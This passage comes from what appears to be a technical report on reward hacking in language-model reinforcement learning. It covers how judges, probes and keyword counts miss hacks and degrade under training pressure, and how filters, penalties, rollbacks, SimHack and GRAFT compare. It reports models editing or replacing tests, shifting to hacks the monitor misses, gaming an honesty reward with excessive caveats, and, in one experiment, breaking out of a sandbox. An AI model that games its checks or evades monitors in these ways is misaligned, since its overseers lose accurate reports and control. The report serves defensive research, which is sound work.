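Even before training could weaken the monitors, the judge missed a third of the hacks and the probe missed half. The expected penalty was therefore too small, and hacking still earned more reward on average than answering honestly. This part of the failure has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. Comparing monitors by accuracy hides the problem, since a monitor can be accurate mainly because it rarely flags honest answers.

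But missed hacks can't explain everything. Under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, hacking earned 0.75 more reward than trying, while under the judge the two earned almost the same. The judge should therefore have done much better than the monitor, but it did no better.

The remaining difference is probably the pattern in the judge's errors. A monitor with random errors flags 70% of hacks of every kind, so the model can't lower its penalty by switching kinds. A real monitor misses some kinds more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common. Across the first three runs with the judge as a penalty, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. If the share of hacks it caught halved, the reward for hacking would rise from 1.48 to about 2.5.

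In the two-version model, the effective penalty on a hack is the penalty on its least-flagged version, provided that the model being trained can find that version. A judge's average accuracy before training is a poor guide to this penalty. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that performed similarly on a fixed set of examples, and the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge.

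A phrase search has the most systematic errors, since it flags every response that contains the phrase and no others. It would probably do worse as a penalty than either of the real monitors, unless the phrase is part of the hack. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't test penalties based on simple counts. They also used one small model and ten runs per condition, so a difference of one or two hacked runs between conditions would mean little.

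Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to prevent hacking, as the model predicts when c is less than b. Large penalties suppressed it more often but sometimes ruined training. In the harshest setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with the trained model giving only incorrect answers.

### Reward, filter or chart

Developers can put a statistic into the reward, use it to filter training data, or keep it out of training and only observe it.

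A filter drops flagged responses before the update, so unlike a penalty, it doesn't push the model away from the flagged hack. A hack without the watched feature still earns its full reward, so a filter also favours hacks it can't detect, though less strongly than a penalty does. In the coding environment, filtering with the probe stopped the model's activations from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's scores, but the model still hacked in some runs. Filtering with the judge was no better than using it as a penalty.

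Even a filter with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every response that replaced the test function without solving the problem. Some responses replaced the function and also contained a correct solution, and others tried to replace it but failed. Neither counted as a hack, so both stayed in the training data, and replacing the function became more common. A filter therefore has to cover both the hack and behaviour close to it.

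Filtering also matters before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with a test file that the models could edit. They first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, though neither learned to cheat when trained without the examples.

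The researchers then varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. With 10% or 20%, two of the 3-billion-parameter models levelled off at cheating rates of about 45% to 52%. With 5%, one levelled off at 19% and the other at 40%. A third model reached about 80% in every case, but took longer to get there with 5%. A filter that cuts hacks from 20% of the data to 5% might therefore prevent some hacking or only delay it.

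A statistic that developers only observe puts no pressure on the model, but it can still become less reliable when they penalize other things. Wong and colleagues took responses from runs that had trained against the Qwen judge and showed them to three judges that had played no part in the training. The accuracy of those three judges had fallen by 30% to 34%. By the same logic, a penalty on "feel free" might make counts of other closing phrases less informative, while the count of an unrelated feature would probably be less affected.

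A penalised monitor can also become less reliable even when no hacking occurs. In one run, the model never hacked, but a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its responses at the start and almost none by the end. The drop in flags therefore didn't reflect a drop in hacking. On a fixed set of hacks, the share the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%, so it had become much less likely to catch a hack later.

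### Choosing between runs

Keeping a statistic off the reward doesn't remove all the pressure on it, because people still use it to choose checkpoints, stop runs and adjust rewards. This pressure is usually much weaker than training, as MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues with an example. Suppose that 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try another method, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

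(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Discarding models until one passes the test takes five or six attempts on average. If developers instead train the model to pass and the test is easy to circumvent, MacDermott expects the probability that the model is aligned to stay near 10%, since training would mostly make detectable misalignment undetectable. The advantage of discarding models depends on having some good methods and a good test. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

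As MacDermott acknowledges, developers don't usually pick at random until something passes. They look for the best result, and this increases the pressure. Suppose that 30% of runs are honest, 65% hack with the visible feature and 5% hack without it. A developer who keeps the first run without an alarm gets a hidden hack 5/35, or 14%, of the time. Another developer completes ten runs and chooses the one with the highest reward among those without an alarm. If hacking earns more than honest work, that developer gets a hidden hack whenever at least one of the ten runs contains one, which happens

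1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

of the time. With 50 runs, the figure is 92%. Reading some responses from the winning run is therefore more important when the developer has chosen it from many.

Choosing the best of N runs can make any kind of run at most N times as common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a related measure for choosing the best of n responses. It is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected distribution has moved from the original:

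KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of ten responses gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. In the two-version example, training had reached about 6.5 nats when 82% of responses were hacks. Best-of-n selection would need about 1,800 candidates to reach the same KL. This comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

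The effect of choosing between checkpoints compounds. A team that chooses between two checkpoints ten times, continuing from the winner each time, could make some variant up to 2^10, or 1,024, times as common. Repeatedly adjusting the reward until an alarm stops firing has a similar effect, even if no single adjustment looks like training against the alarm.

Selection also makes the chosen run look better than it is. If the count equals the real amount of hacking plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

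real improvement = apparent improvement × Var(real) / (Var(real) + Var(noise)).

When noise accounts for half of the variance between runs, half of the apparent improvement is real. Under these assumptions, stronger selection still helps on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. When the gap between the measure and the goal has a long tail, optimising the measure too hard can harm the goal.

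Word counts can easily have such errors. The forecasting model that shrank its outputs to nine tokens would score perfectly on any count of unwanted phrases, and so would a broken model that wrote nothing. Rejecting runs whose counts are outside a normal range is safer than searching for the run with the lowest count.

### When penalties work

MacDermott's conclusion that training against a misalignment detector is doomed seems too strong as a general rule for reward hacking. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, points out that training generally takes the path of least resistance. If the model has another way to do well, evading the penalty only has to be harder than learning the behaviour developers want. In the two-version model, b is the hack's advantage over an honest answer, so it shrinks as honest answers improve, and a moderate d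 may then be enough.

Length control is the clearest success with an output statistic. GR3's length penalty and ODIN's separate length score both worked while training continued to optimise the reward. When a reward model overvalues length itself, length is part of the hack, so the model being trained can't exploit that preference with short answers.

Better monitors can also work as penalties. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs in the same coding environment. It detected about 92% of hacks in held-out examples, enough to reduce the reward for hacking to about 0.7. When they repeated the three runs with the probe as a penalty, no hacking occurred and the probe's scores didn't shift. The penalty also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds, but the probe's scores shifted as much as those of the ordinary probe. A penalty can therefore suppress hacking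 while making the monitor less useful as a detector.

Training that probe required labelled hacks, and the researchers had those labels only because a program could check each solution against the real tests. Such labels are seldom available for real tasks, and where they are, developers could put the check directly into the reward.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more broadly for penalties, on the grounds that leading alignment methods already train on proxies for desired behaviour and current models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes a middle position, arguing that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it, because what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. The editing test is a reasonable way to divide output statistics between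 these uses. A feature that the hack needs is a candidate for a penalty, while one that only accompanies the hack is more useful for monitoring.

Nanda is more worried about monitors that developers keep retraining during a run, because this trains against whatever makes the behaviour detectable. Penalising each new telltale phrase as soon as someone notices it would have much the same effect. Each penalty removes another phrase from the charts, leaving the hacks that nobody yet knows how to count.

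## What can be done after an alarm?

After a count sets off an alarm, a developer's options range from reading a few of the model's outputs to subtracting reward whenever the watched feature appears. The table starts with the options that put the least pressure on that feature.

| Response | What it fixes | Main cost | Does the count stay informative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read rollouts | Nothing yet, but it shows whether the change is bad | Reading time | Yes |
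| Pause the run | Stops the hack from spreading | Idle hardware | Yes |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Removes what the model has learned | Lost training | Yes, unless repeated until the alarm stays silent |
| Repair the reward or environment | Removes the cause | Staff time | Yes, if the repair covers more than the watched phrase |
| Change the task mix | Makes hacking less attractive | Less practice on hard tasks | Yes, with a new baseline |
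| Route flagged updates to spare parameters | Removes the hack after training | Some lost skill | Mostly |
| Filter flagged rollouts | Stops flagged hacks from being reinforced | Lost data | Less |
| Penalise flagged rollouts | Discourages flagged hacks | Punishes honest answers flagged by mistake | Least |

### Reading and pausing

If 7% of a batch of 256 responses contain a keyword, someone can read all 18 of them alongside other answers to the same prompts. Someone also needs to read responses without the keyword, because a second version of the hack may not contain it. If a random sample of 60 such responses contains no hacks, the hacking rate among responses without the keyword is probably below 5%.

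Large logs need a first search that takes little compute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, much smaller search had missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Although this search investigated past incidents rather than a training alarm, the same two stages would suit a training log. The first stage has to use broad criteria because the transcripts it leaves out are not reviewed.

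A hack can spread while people investigate the alarm. One that grows as fast as the planted word "forgotten" would go from 7% to 50% of responses in about 11 steps. Pausing training prevents this but leaves expensive hardware idle. If the trainer saves checkpoints often, the developer can instead let the run continue and discard the steps since the alarm if the hack turns out to be real.

Developers can also pause only part of a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer while it built a new monitor, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand.

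### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, a habit that had spread from training prompts that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that didn't. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that preceded this behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

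The company doesn't explain how its staff noticed the problem, so the case doesn't show that a count raised the alarm. A count could easily have caught the first habit, because the word "reviewer" should almost never appear in answers to prompts that don't contain it. An increase in caveats would be harder to interpret, because an honesty reward ought to produce more of them.

Anthropic needed both to roll back the weights and to repair the reward. In the simple model of training, removing a feature's bonus stops its growth but doesn't reverse it unless the feature makes answers worse, so a harmless habit stays at the level it has reached. Restoring the old weights removes the habit, but training on the same reward would produce it again.

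The checkpoint has to come from before the rise began, which may be well before the alarm. A keyword whose rate rises from 2% to the alarm limit of 7.25% has gained 1.3 units of log-odds. That would take about 13 steps at the pace of the "feel free" hack and about 350 at the pace of the three-part format. Running probe prompts on saved checkpoints can locate the start. If the rate rose steadily, testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining range would find the start among 30 checkpoints in about five tests. Responses from after that point should also stay out of the fine-tuning data for later models, or the habit may come back.

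### Repairing the reward or the environment

OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality, then removed that reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already retired the personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. That drop occurred because fewer conversations used the Nerdy prompt, and it doesn't show that the model's underlying tendency had changed. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the instruction against such mentions in Codex's prompt only suppressed the tendency. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back.

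Setting a hack's advantage to zero stops both its visible and hidden versions from growing, so the count remains a fair sign of whether the hack is present. A penalty affects only the visible version. OpenAI's filter on creature words is closer to a penalty, so a low goblin count in a later model is now weaker evidence that its rewards are free of similar quirks.

Before restarting training, a developer can test a repaired reward by rescoring stored rollouts with it. Among responses to the same prompt, those with the flagged feature should no longer have higher advantages than those without it. The test set should include any hidden versions of the feature found while reading rollouts.

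Companies with many environments may find problems faster than they can fix them. Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training.

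Leaving known loopholes in place can lower the quality of a model's answers and also lead to more serious misbehavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it had not misbehaved as much before this training. Loopholes were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment shows what can happen in a bad case but not how likely it is.

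### Adding easier problems

Developers can also make honest work more rewarding. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 coding problems, all of which had the loophole that let the model replace its tests. The model initially solved about 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set hacked, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set. Among runs that hacked, those on the easy set finished about four percentage points higher on the shared test set. With only ten runs per set, a difference as large as six against ten would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger, and the trend also appeared in runs with monitors. When the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, hacking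 rates barely changed, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacks outright.

The reward formula suggests why. If the model solves a share s of the problems and there is no monitor, a hack's average advantage over an honest attempt is

3.5 − (0.5 + 3s) = 3(1 − s),

which is 2.4 points at a solve rate of 20% but only 1.5 at 49%. Hacking still pays more, but training favours it less strongly.

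Problems can also be too easy. Prime Intellect's planted word spread quickly when the task was trivial. In the biography environment, easier prompts made one of Wong and colleagues' monitoring setups slightly worse at preventing hacking. The most useful problems to add are probably those the model solves some of the time. Adding them changes the prompt mix, so the developer needs new baselines for any counts on ordinary rollouts.

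The order of the problems also matters. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. Spreading easy problems throughout the run avoids this.

### Predicting the onset of the next run

Before restarting a run, a developer can use SimHack, a simulator built by Deng and colleagues, to estimate which settings will delay the hack. This doesn't require training the full model. SimHack treats each training prompt as having three possible outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else.

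1. Sample many responses from the starting model to estimate the probability of each outcome on each prompt.
2. Follow the planned recipe to choose the prompts for a step, and draw simulated outcomes from those probabilities.
3. Give each outcome a GRPO-style advantage, and update the probabilities on every prompt.
4. Continue to the end of the run, and record the first step at which at least half of the simulated rollouts are hacks.
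5. Repeat the simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The third step does most of the work. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking, relative to the "anything else" outcome, on one prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + s · (m · Δ + u),

where s scales with the learning rate, and m and u depend on the outcomes just drawn. The term m strengthens or weakens the existing shift, while u lets a successful hack on one prompt make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns how outcomes determine m and u from real training runs. A separate shift tracks correct answers.

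The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on Qwen3-4B, which differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual median onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions based on the real runs.

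One of the eight recipes, which used a low learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because hacking rarely or never took over and the median onset was the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have hacked, which a cautious developer would care about more than the median.

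Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, and runs from the same starting model had very different onsets under different recipes. More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because they give the model more chances to find a rare hack. In the environment that showed the model example tests, the hacks that eventually dominated were rarer at first than other wrong answers that passed the examples. A baseline rate is therefore useful for setting an alarm, but it gives only a rough idea of when onset will come.

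To test SimHack on a practical decision, the researchers used it to simulate prompt orderings and chose four of their own designs that looked promising. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orderings: random, easy first, hack-prone first and hack-prone last. The share of correct, honest solutions before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, the paper doesn't report real runs of the designs that the researchers rejected after simulation, so part of the delay may come from the designs themselves rather than from using SimHack to choose among them.

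The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The first step took additional compute, because the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 prompts. That is about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generated. Sampling without training takes less compute per response, and the results can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method makes the most sense for comparing many recipes.

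SimHack also needs a label for every rollout in its reference runs, and it can simulate only prompts from the same pool. It can't warn of a hack that nobody has identified. It could be useful after an alarm, though, because the developer may then know the hack, have a way to detect it and need to plan the run again.

### Routing updates with GRAFT

If the loophole has to stay, the developer can use flags to control where the model stores what it learns. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It works like this:

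1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Generate rollouts with both adapters switched on, and score them with the ordinary reward.
3. Use a monitor to flag suspected hacks.
4. Let unflagged rollouts update both adapters, but let flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
5. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself on similar tasks without the loophole, called anchor tasks.
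6. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The double strength in step 4 makes up for updating only one adapter. Without it, flagged behaviour would grow more slowly than other behaviour, and the flag would act as a mild penalty.

GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the mean reward used to compute advantages. Suppose a group has two flagged hacks with a reward of 1, an honest correct answer with a reward of 1 and an honest wrong answer with a reward of 0. The mean of all four rewards is 0.75, so before scaling the honest answers would get advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter would learn mostly what to avoid. Without the hacks, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

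The main test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles with an editable test file. The monitor caught every hack that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind. The table gives the rate of all hacks after training.

| Method | Responses that hacked |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged responses | About 26% to 28% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, but no routing | About 22% |
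| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the hacks visible to the monitor, but the model learned to delete the rule that each number may be used only once. With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses contained the visible hack before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, and almost none did afterwards. The model still improved at the puzzles, by 16 percentage points according to the paper's text and 19 according to its detailed results.

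The two-version model helps explain why the hidden hacks didn't take over. Without a penalty, the visible and hidden versions earn the same reward and grow at the same rate, so a visible version that starts 100 times as common stays 100 times as common. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, in which most of the learning from unflagged hacks also happens in the forget adapter, but they say their evidence for these is limited.

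In six smaller environments with the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, some monitors were simple word searches. In one environment, the model answered questions about objects and earned 0.1 extra for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged all of these except "indeed", and with a penalty on flagged responses, the model consistently wrote "indeed". Across the six environments, models trained with penalties or filtering still hacked, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced hacking more than either method. However, the anchor tasks in these tests were the original tasks with a penalty on flagged responses, and they made up a fifth of the rollouts. The flag therefore affected part of the reward, unlike in the Qwen3-8B test.

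The largest test fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, with supervision, on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method was run only once.

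GRAFT often left models worse at the task than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the forget adapter. If the model comes to hack on every prompt, it produces no honest answers to learn from, and deleting the adapter can't supply the missing skill. The hidden hacks can also survive. When the researchers swapped the visible and hidden words in an addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail and did not test LLM judges as monitors, so the comparison probably favours GRAFT.

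The main advantage for monitoring a feature's count is that training puts little pressure on the model to drop the feature. The count should cover outputs generated both with and without the forget adapter. A high rate with the adapter and a baseline rate without it would show that the adapter had absorbed the visible hack as intended.

### Filters and penalties

Filters and penalties are the easiest uses of a flag to set up, but they put the most optimization pressure on the feature. Wong and colleagues studied a medical task in which the model could earn half credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. They improved their results by filtering with a more sensitive activation probe and using easier questions. Hacking fell by 22 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by about one point.

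The same approach reduced hallucination in the biographies by only nine points, because the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. A stronger LLM judge with a lower threshold, also used with easier prompts, reduced it by 86 points. Lower thresholds also flag more honest answers, which a filter discards and a penalty discourages.

Checking whether a filter or penalty has worked requires a measure that wasn't used to filter or penalize responses, because the original count can mislead. Ward and colleagues ranked their Countdown-Code models using only information a developer could see, by subtracting twice the rate of detectable hacks from the proxy reward. Excluding GRAFT, the top-ranked model was one trained with a penalty. The monitor's count indicated that it had stopped cheating, but it was still hacking on 28% of its responses.
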